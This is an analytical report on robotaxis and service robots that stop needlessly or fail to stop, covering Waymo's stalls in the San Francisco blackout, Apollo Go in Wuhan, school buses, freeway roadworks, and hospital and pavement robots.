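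Waymo gave a similar explanation when one of its cars stopped in a junction shortly before 9 a.m. and held up traffic until staff moved it. A spokesperson added that such events were rare for the distance driven. That may well have been true, but the count of 92 isn't enough to check it. The count includes only reported incidents, and the city couldn't calculate a rate from it without detailed operating data, which both companies tried to keep confidential.

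The cars also failed to stop when they should have. In June 2022, a Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using at a fire. In January 2023, another approached a fire scene, and firefighters broke its front window to stop it.

The state regulator nevertheless approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. City agencies objected in the SFMTA's *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19144* that the approval set no limit on fleet size and required no data on street interference. That same month, the City and County of San Francisco asked in *CPUC Status Conference* (2023), a set of slides for the regulator, how robotaxis that block emergency crews would be cleared, and how quickly.

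### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent and waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

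The timeline below combines the account in Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some lights are dark, and Waymo notices no particular trouble |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
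| About 15:00 | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers report a Waymo blocking the way to a burning building, and ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
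| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time |

A team of agents that copes on a normal day can be overwhelmed during a blackout. Suppose, in a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car needs one minute of help per hour. On average, 50 agents are busy, so a team of 70 is enough. Then a blackout leaves 500 of the cars needing a minute of help after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,500 cars still occupy 42 agents, which leaves only 28 for the 500 affected by the blackout.

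Those 28 agents can answer 28 requests a minute, but 500 moving cars would send 100. The queue grows until only 140 cars are moving, because 140 cars send 28 requests a minute. The other 360 stand still for about 13 minutes at a time. If the cars asked only once in every 20 minutes of driving, they would send 25 requests a minute and the agents could keep up. Cutting needless requests can therefore work as well as hiring more agents.

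Stalled cars also blocked one another, which the example leaves out. Smith points out that an agent may have to free one car before advice to the car behind it is useful. A system that handles requests separately, in order of arrival, may waste answers on cars that are still blocked.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes several outside experts who at first suspected a different cause, that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between cars and agents. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the later evidence fairly well, since more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But the fire crew at the substation met a stalled car almost three hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog doesn't explain every stop.

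#### How many cars stalled?

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The area had 829 cars in it for any part of that time, so each car made nearly two long stops on average. Several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the summary of a city hearing by SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, mistakenly counted each stop as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were there.

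The 1,593 stops include cars in ordinary traffic jams and cars waiting for an agent, so not all of them were needless or blocked anyone. A two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one, and Waymo has kept the durations and locations confidential. The company told KQED that its staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews moved two more, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars.

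The city counted far fewer, with 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car, and seven blocked public transport, including one vehicle that a Waymo held up for 41 minutes. The city considers this a large undercount because its staff were too busy to write reports. The number of stops that obstructed somebody is probably well above 42 and well below 1,593.

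The stalled cars also took up dispatchers' time on a day when emergency calls were about 40% above average. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

#### Trusting the car's own judgement

Waymo has since changed its software so that staff can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there ask for fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests also alerts the company. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum the extra check was counterproductive in the blackout. She said that in such conditions the car should sometimes proceed even if nobody has answered.

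This should prevent many needless stops, but it also removes a check that may have caught some real errors. How much safety is lost depends on how often an agent would have told the car to wait when it was about to go, a rate that Waymo knows and could publish. If that happened once in 10,000 requests, the checks protected almost nobody and did not justify the disruption they caused during the blackout. If it happened once in 50, 7,000 unchecked crossings could include about 140 wrong decisions, though few would end in a crash.

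Fortune reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, blamed the problems during the blackout on an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. An earlier suspension would have helped only if the cars could still reach a parking place, since recalling them also sends them through junctions where the traffic lights are out. Most of the city's reports came after the service had stopped.

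### A fleet-wide stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stop in the road in Wuhan at about 8:57 p.m. Some halted in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic police officer said the stoppage had affected at least 100 cars, Reuters (2026) reports.

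The police blamed a "system failure" and gave no further explanation at the time. They said nobody was hurt and passengers could get out safely. But GDN Online reports that some passengers hesitated to open the doors because of the heavy traffic. Staying in the car and getting out are both unsafe for someone in the middle lane of an elevated road.

Most of the stalled cars in San Francisco could drive and were waiting for an agent to answer, but the cars in Wuhan could not move, so more agents might not have helped there. The stoppage shows why a safe state designed for one car can fail when a whole fleet enters it. Traffic goes round a single car stopped in a lane, but a hundred cars stopping at once can close the road and hold up the crews sent to remove them.

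The official report of no injuries is hard to verify. The newsletter Understanding AI found that several crashes seemed to have resulted from the stoppage, and noted that the Chinese government publishes no crash data for robotaxis. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newsletter that censors remove posts about robotaxis that crash or cause problems in public.

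### Blocked emergency crews and the letter of July 2026

When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through a loudspeaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes time and occupies someone who should be working on the emergency.

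These cases continued after the blackout. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The next day, San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing. City departments asked the company to link their alerts about emergency scenes directly to its software, but its representative wouldn't commit. A state law would soon require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin also told federal regulators that Waymo's performance was "backsliding".

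On 8 July 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called a car that can't deal safely with these crews a danger to the public. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month. The letter did not include the number of incidents, and The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that it specified no penalties.

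The letter covers two opposite errors. Some cars blocked the paths of ambulances, while others drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A company can't fix both by making its cars stop more readily or less readily. A car has to recognise the emergency and then leave the area, which may mean driving past a point where it would normally wait.

In July, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would require companies to give emergency services a response guide and a rescue sheet for their cars. These would help crews move a stalled car faster, but the crews would still have to move it. The problem continued into November, when Waymo recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California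 had banned Waymo's cars from freeways earlier that month.

### How much time do passengers and other drivers lose?

There seem to be no sound public data on how much needless stops lengthen robotaxi trips. A fair comparison would need human drivers on the same routes at the same times of day. It would also have to separate needless stops from other causes of delay, such as keeping to the speed limit or avoiding freeways.

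The blackout figures give a lower bound on how long the cars stood still on one bad day. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least 53 hours, or nearly four minutes per car. Some of that time was spent in ordinary traffic jams, but many stops must have lasted much longer than two minutes.

These figures don't include other people's delays. If a stalled robotaxi holds up a tram with 60 passengers for 41 minutes, the passengers lose 41 hours in total, more than three quarters of that minimum for the entire fleet.

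## Have driverless cars also been too bold?

Waymo has tried to make its cars less timid. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A Waymo will now cross the double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would, although drivers aren't normally supposed to.

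According to Bindley in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a Waymo that reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car used to let the other driver go first. By late 2025 it was more likely to take its turn. One frequent passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now uses them there, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her. A man on a crosswalk was surprised when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he was out of its way. Police in San Bruno pulled a Waymo over for an illegal U-turn. Waymo said it had not intended to make its cars break rules.

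These are a few anecdotes, and nobody has published how often such things happened before and after the change. Crash figures show no obvious harm. Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of 2025, according to Understanding AI, and was the same in June 2026. But a car can do something dangerous many times before anyone is hurt, and by then regulators were investigating several kinds of missed stop.

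### Taking a risk or misreading the scene

A driverless car may fail to stop because its software detects a danger but is set to keep driving despite the risk, or because it doesn't recognise the danger at all. Only the first kind of failure comes from a badly chosen caution setting.

Suppose that entering a closed lane is 20 times as bad as avoiding an open one. The car should keep out whenever it estimates the chance of a closure at more than about 5%. If it estimates 30% and enters anyway, it is too bold, and more assertive tuning could be the reason. If it has missed the cones and estimates 0.1%, no sensible caution setting would keep it out, because a car that avoided every lane with a 0.1% chance of closure would constantly avoid open lanes.

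### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The Austin school district documented 19 cases and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report.

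Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then wrongly treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on to clear the path.

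The error started with a bad prediction, but the car's priorities were also wrong. It should have stayed put while the lights were flashing, even if it was blocking the bus. A feature meant to prevent one kind of needless stop had led to missed stops. Waymo's fix changed the car's priorities, so the problem was partly too little caution.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault, and finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update. The fix may still have helped, since the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the later incidents could accumulate over a much longer period. But the later incidents do mean that the cars also pass buses for other reasons.

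One of those reasons was human error. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. Other vehicles then drove past the bus, which prompted the car to send a query to a remote agent about whether the bus had its signals on. The car had been cautious enough in stopping, but the agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin.

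Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if somebody notices and reports it, so the cars' own recordings would be better evidence.

### Driving into flood water

The clearest case of a car accepting a risk occurred on 20 April 2026, when a Waymo with nobody inside reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

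Slowing down was a poor compromise, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. Stopping on a fast, wet road would also have been dangerous. Waymo hasn't said how its software compared the two risks.

Waymo recalled the software on all 3,791 of its cars. It temporarily stopped them from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction prevents a repeat without improving how the cars handle flooded roads. It also rules out many safe trips, since most of those roads will usually be dry enough to use.

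### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway roadworks several times in 2026. The timeline comes mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
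| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, Waymos pass ramp closure signs and enter roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame |
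| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. The cause in the Bay Area is less clear. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the roadworks "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, but a passenger can't tell what the software detected.

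If a car enters a closed lane to keep away from a merging truck, for example, it lowers the risk of hitting the truck but endangers the road workers. Making the car more cautious about traffic would make this error more likely, so designers can't correct such failures with a single setting for overall caution.

The June update improved recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Slowing down can help even when recognition is imperfect, as long as the software flags a possible work zone. The incidents in October and November show that these changes weren't enough.

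### California's freeway ban and the November recall

Police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Hogan attributes the car's behavior to software that could not interpret an unfamiliar situation. That seems likely, but a simple rule never to overtake a police car with its lights on would have worked here without any understanding of traffic breaks.

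California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from freeways, and published the order six days later. It found that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering active work zones with people and equipment in them. The Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department set no date for a decision.

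Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody had been hurt. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days is about two a week. That may be rare for the distance driven, but nobody can check unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. Even if each incident had a 10% chance of injuring somebody, the chance of no injuries in eleven incidents would be 31%. A road worker hit at freeway speed would probably die, so the department had good reason not to wait for a collision.

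On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember the last signal and wait. Waymo had completed its fix for this problem on 6 November.

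### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of that car, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb by herself.

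Waymo argues that a human driver could not have braked as quickly. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, so the braking clearly helped. It is harder to say whether 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars that could hide a child. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet (12 m) away.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253, while stopping from 15 mph reduces it by only 225. With the same reaction time and braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would therefore have stopped just short of the girl. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds to a 100 m stretch.

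This calculation relies on hindsight, since a child who ran out slightly closer to the car would have been hit at either speed. But it shows that how fast the car drove before the child appeared was a matter of caution, even though it responded to her quickly. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the software had recognised the school traffic, or whether assertive tuning affected the car's speed. Federal investigations are still open.

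### When a stopped car should stay where it is

After hitting the girl, the Waymo stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise crash of October 2023 had already shown why a car should not pull over by itself after hitting someone.

A car with a human driver had hit the woman in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of the driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it pulled over. In its recall the next month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled out of traffic.

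Pulling over is usually the right thing to do, and critics want robotaxis that stall in traffic lanes to do it. In this case, it was far more dangerous than blocking the lane. Even though the car had misread the scene, a rule to stay still after any collision until somebody had checked under the car could have protected the woman. Such a rule would cause many needless delays, but most would last only a few minutes if an agent answered quickly.

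### Did assertive tuning cause these failures?

The school bus failures best fit the timing of a shift toward more assertive driving. The faulty software release reached most of the fleet in September 2025, the same month as the U-turn in San Bruno. But Waymo blamed a new prediction method and has not said whether the release also made the cars more assertive, so the timing is little more than a reason to suspect a link.

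The flood and roadworks recalls suggest otherwise, because both cover software going back to March 2022, when Waymos were still known for their timidity. The older versions may not have made the same mistakes, though, since a recall can cover software that nobody has tested for the fault. More mistakes on freeways would also be expected even if the software had stayed the same, because Waymo began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025. Expansion to new cities has a similar effect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a growing fleet that keeps meeting situations it isn't prepared for.

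There is therefore no public evidence that assertive tuning caused any of these failures, although it can't be ruled out for the school buses or for the speed in Santa Monica. Waymo could test this by replaying the recorded encounters with its earlier, more timid settings. If the car still drives past the bus or into the closed lane, returning to those settings would bring back the needless stops without making the car stop when it should.

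## How have stops affected robots in hospitals, shops, homes and on pavements?

Service robots' stops rarely make the news, and few authorities collect reports of them. The most detailed public logs come from two university projects about ten years ago, in which researchers recorded distances, failures and calls for help. Companies that run robots in hospitals, in shops and on pavements don't seem to publish comparable stop counts. The evidence for hospitals and pavements is mostly field studies, simulations and individual complaints, and there is hardly any for shops.

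### The STRANDS robots in a care home and an office

STRANDS was a European research project that put wheeled robots to work in 2014 and 2015. In a large care home in Vienna, a robot guided visitors and showed residents the daily menu and news. In an office in Tewkesbury, England, a robot patrolled for the security company G4S and checked for problems such as fire doors left open. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports that the robots ran for 104 days over four deployments and covered 116 km.

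For the two 2015 deployments, the researchers also counted the robots' attempts to get moving again after a failure. They rated an attempt successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre.

| Why the robot halted | What it did | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something pressed its bumper | Asked people nearby to push it clear | 325 | 177 |
| It found no path | Waited and tried again, backed up or asked for help | 1,700 | 707 |
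| It got stuck on carpet | Tried to drive faster | 263 | 16 |

A robot could need several attempts to recover from a single halt, so the 900 successful recoveries are a better guide to the number of separate halts than the 2,288 attempts. By that count, the robots halted and recovered about 14 times a day, or once every 75 m of the 67.7 km they covered in those two deployments.

When the robot's bumper is pressed, its drive cuts out, so it can't free itself. People presumably pushed it clear about 177 times, or nearly three times a day. The total number of rescues must be higher, because the robot also asked for help when it couldn't find a path.

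The bumper halts are also evidence that the robot stopped too late, since it had already touched something. In the office, they happened mainly near doors and desks, so the robot had probably hit furniture in most cases. Staying stopped after hitting furniture protected nobody, but a bumper responds the same way to a desk and a person's leg.

The longest run lasted 28 days despite three rescues a day, because a run ended only when the robot failed beyond recovery or needed expert help it hadn't requested. If a passer-by pushed the robot off a door frame at its request, the run continued. None of the seven runs in 2015 ended because something blocked the robot. A decorator ended one by switching the robot off, bugs in the project's software ended two, and other hardware or software faults ended four.

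Hawes and colleagues point out that a robot can easily achieve a long run by doing nothing, so they also report the share of permitted hours spent on tasks. This was 54% in the care home and 51% in the office in 2015. The remaining hours can include charging, so they don't measure time lost to halts.

### The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon

The four CoBots were wheeled robots that carried objects, delivered messages and escorted visitors, mostly in two buildings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that they covered 1,006 km in 1,279.5 hours between 2011 and 2014. Operators had to correct a robot's estimate of its position 222 times, in 196 of 3,199 deployments. More than 80% of these corrections came within the first 500 m, largely because the operator had entered the wrong starting position.

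These 222 corrections can't be compared with the 900 STRANDS recoveries, because the CoBot figure leaves out every stop for a person, a closed door or a lift unless the robot had lost track of its position.

Hawes and colleagues calculate that the average run was 58 hours and 2.7 km for the STRANDS robots, against 23 minutes and 0.31 km for the CoBots. Much of the difference arose because the STRANDS robots could dock by themselves to charge and the CoBots couldn't.

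Distance is also a poor measure of reliability. *Sobi* (2021) describes a guide robot that patrolled 66.6 km indoors in 16 days, almost as far as the STRANDS robots went in 62 days in 2015. But Sobi's job was to patrol, and it drove for 5.5 hours on an average weekday, while the care home robot often stood still so people could use its screen.

The CoBot totals give a rough upper limit on the time the robots could have lost to stops. *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments* (Biswas and Veloso, 2013) gives their normal driving speed as 0.75 m/s. At that speed, 1,006 km takes 373 hours, or 29% of the logged time. For the other 71%, the robots were standing still or driving more slowly. Obstructions probably account for only part of this, since the robots also waited for lifts and for people to load them.

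CoBots had no arms, so someone had to press the lift buttons for them. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) describes a two-week trial in which one robot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, about four minutes each. Of these tasks, 66 involved a lift. People helped readily. If nobody was at the lift, the robot could look for a helper in a nearby office. This finished tasks four minutes sooner on average than waiting at the lift, but the helper had to leave their desk.

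#### Stopping for people, sunlight and bumps

When people blocked a corridor, a CoBot stopped in front of them and asked to be excused instead of looking for another route. Biswas and Veloso defend this caution because many corridors had glass walls that the robot's sensors couldn't detect. A robot looking for a way around people might have mistaken the glass for a gap. The CoBots never came close to hitting the glass, but they stood still for longer when corridors were busy.

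Two sensor faults had opposite effects. The laser scanner once failed and reported the maximum distance in every direction, as if the robot were in an empty hall. The robot drove into the corner of a wall, and a bystander pressed the emergency stop. Direct sunlight made the sensors return invalid readings, which the software treated as an obstacle right in front of the robot. The robot stopped and emailed the researchers if the readings hadn't recovered after five minutes. Treating missing data as an obstacle is safer, but it didn't help with the broken scanner because its readings looked valid.

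Some needless stops were easy to prevent. Metal joints in the floor sometimes shook a USB connection loose, and the wheels halted when they received no command for 50 milliseconds. The researchers slowed the robots to 0.3 m/s for half a metre at each joint. This added one second per crossing, and the problem didn't return.

People sometimes stopped the robots on purpose. One occupant, apparently annoyed by the noise, blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The robot was right to stop, and it emailed for help. Only a person could discover that the noise was the problem, and the researchers afterwards made the robots pass that office more slowly.

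### Hospital robots and the staff who help them

Hospitals have used delivery robots for decades, with results that depend heavily on the ward. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes a hospital where staff experiences of an autonomous delivery robot differed dramatically between the medical and post-natal units. According to Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?*, the post-natal unit had fewer emergencies and less multitasking, and a member of the maintenance staff was always there to load the linen. Staff in that unit regarded the robot as a useful colleague. A robot waiting at the door causes little disruption on a ward where somebody is free to deal with it.

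There is little recent evidence from working hospitals. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues) reports on 53 hours of observation at a large New England hospital, mostly in 2023. The researchers saw so few robots in use that they shifted the study to what was keeping robots out, and listed 78 barriers. They conclude that robots currently suit background jobs best.

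They also summarise pilots of Moxi, a delivery robot from the American company Diligent Robotics. In one pilot, the robot had travelled 298 miles (480 km) by the time of the report, and staff estimated anecdotally that it delivered medication four times as fast as they did. Neither figure shows how often the robot stopped or who had to help it.

The time staff spend on robots is easier to study in simulations. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) replayed 33,079 real transport requests from the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany, but they had to assume the staffing, the urgency of each item and the time each step takes.

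In the simulation, sending a blood sample by robot takes about six minutes of staff time, not counting the walks to the robot. Staff spend one minute loading the sample, about two minutes coordinating with the robot, 0.8 minutes receiving the sample and two minutes cleaning the robot afterwards. The robot also has a 2% chance of a fault that takes an average of 12 minutes to fix, which adds an average of 0.24 minutes per trip.

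On these assumptions, faults make up only about 4% of the staff's work for the robot, so eliminating them would save just 14 seconds per trip. Coordination, cleaning and faults together take about 4.3 minutes more than a delivery by hand, enough time for a porter to walk 310 m. A robot therefore saves staff time only on trips longer than that, and the walks to load and unload it raise the threshold further.

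Robots also often need help when staff are busy. Siwek and Świetlicka found that when the dispatch software was set to minimise delays, 46% of robot trips began when every porter was busy, compared with 18% when it assigned robot trips at random. The software tended to use robots when porters were scarce, but the robots then needed help from those same porters. Sending a robot only when someone was free to help halved calls to staff and made deliveries slightly less late. Most of that gain came from using the robots less, and deliveries by porters alone had the lowest average lateness.

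*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) reports an earlier simulation by the same researchers, with the same requests but a much smaller staff. Two robots took up 56 minutes of porters' time per 100 beds each day. The robots were supposed to give porters more free time in blocks of at least ten minutes, but that time fell by 11.5 minutes.

A field study on a nuclear medicine ward had a broadly similar result. According to Siwek and Świetlicka's summary, a delivery robot and a communication app had no direct effect over seven months on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. The study covered only one ward and doesn't show whether stops caused this result.

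#### Who pays when a robot halts in a busy corridor?

Neither simulation includes a robot stopping for people in a corridor, although those stops may affect more people than the handovers do. Hospital corridors have the least room when they are busiest. In the design workshops of *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), one participant described emergency department aisles that narrow as trolleys line the walls, and another had seen nurses walking sideways.

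If a robot 0.6 m wide stops beside a parked trolley that takes up 0.8 m of a 2.4 m corridor, it leaves at most one metre, which is enough for a nurse but not for a bed about a metre wide. If two porters and a patient wait 30 seconds behind the robot, together they lose a minute and a half. The robot's log records only a 30-second stop, and the hospital may still count the trip as saving time.

The people delayed by a halted robot are often not the ones who benefit from its delivery. The laboratory gets its sample without sending anyone, while passing porters, patients and nurses from other wards have to wait. A ward manager who judges the robot by its deliveries would not notice these delays. Recording how long people wait behind a halted robot would help, though it requires a camera or an observer.

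Some hospitals explicitly decide whether people or robots should wait. A 2024 photograph in one of the Siwek and Świetlicka papers shows service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut with signs that read "Robot Has Priority". The rule shortens the robot's stops by making people wait instead, which may be reasonable at a quiet hour but less so if a porter is waiting with a patient.

In shops, a cleaning robot that stops in a narrow aisle blocks customers, and an employee has to leave the till to move it. Without public logs, people outside the companies can't tell how often this happens. They can't estimate it from the hospital figures either, because shop robots do different work and customers have no duty to help them.

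### Pavement robots and disabled pedestrians

Most people can step around a delivery robot that has stopped on a pavement, so they find it a minor nuisance. A participant in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* recalled an "instant dislike" of a campus robot that blocked a narrow pavement and forced people onto the grass. Someone in a wheelchair may not be able to cross the grass or get down the kerb, so a stopped robot can block their way.

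The best-known complaint came from Pittsburgh in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street near the University of Pittsburgh when a Starship Technologies delivery robot blocked the kerb ramp she needed. By her account, the robot didn't move as the traffic light changed, and she had to force her chair up the kerb beside the ramp to get out of the road. The university paused the robot trial.

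A robot that waits at the kerb stays out of traffic and doesn't drive at pedestrians, but it can block the ramp for wheelchair users. American accessibility rules allow a kerb ramp to be as narrow as 36 inches (0.91 m), so a robot about 0.6 m wide would leave only 0.3 m, less than half the width of a typical wheelchair. The ramp was a bad choice of safe state, like a traffic lane for a driverless car, because stopping there left somebody else in the path of traffic.

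A sensor that detects the wheelchair wouldn't solve this if the robot's only response to a person nearby is to stand still, because detecting her would keep it on the ramp. The robot has to recognise the ramp as a place to keep clear and wait to one side or, if nobody is behind it, back away when someone approaches.

Similar complaints have continued. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, appeared to show a Serve Robotics robot cut in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stop, after which the two collided. If so, the robot's stop contributed to the collision. A single video can't show how common such encounters are, and operators don't seem to publish the figures that would help, such as the number of stops per kilometre, how long they last and how many happen on ramps and crossings.

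The only systematic figures come from *Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025), a very small observational study of 25 encounters between pedestrians and Serve's robots in the same city. Eleven people (44%) veered, five (20%) stopped or slowed down and nine (36%) did neither. Reactions were stronger on narrow pavements and when the robot approached head-on. In dense crowds, some people stepped into the street to get past.

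Marohn calls the study preliminary, and its sample is too small to give firm percentages. Eleven of the 25 people veered, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The figures for narrow pavements and dense crowds come from even fewer people. The study measured pedestrians' behaviour but not how often the robots stopped, and it gives no separate results for wheelchair users. The results suggest that people often move to avoid the robot, so it may seem to travel smoothly through a crowd because pedestrians keep stopping or stepping aside.

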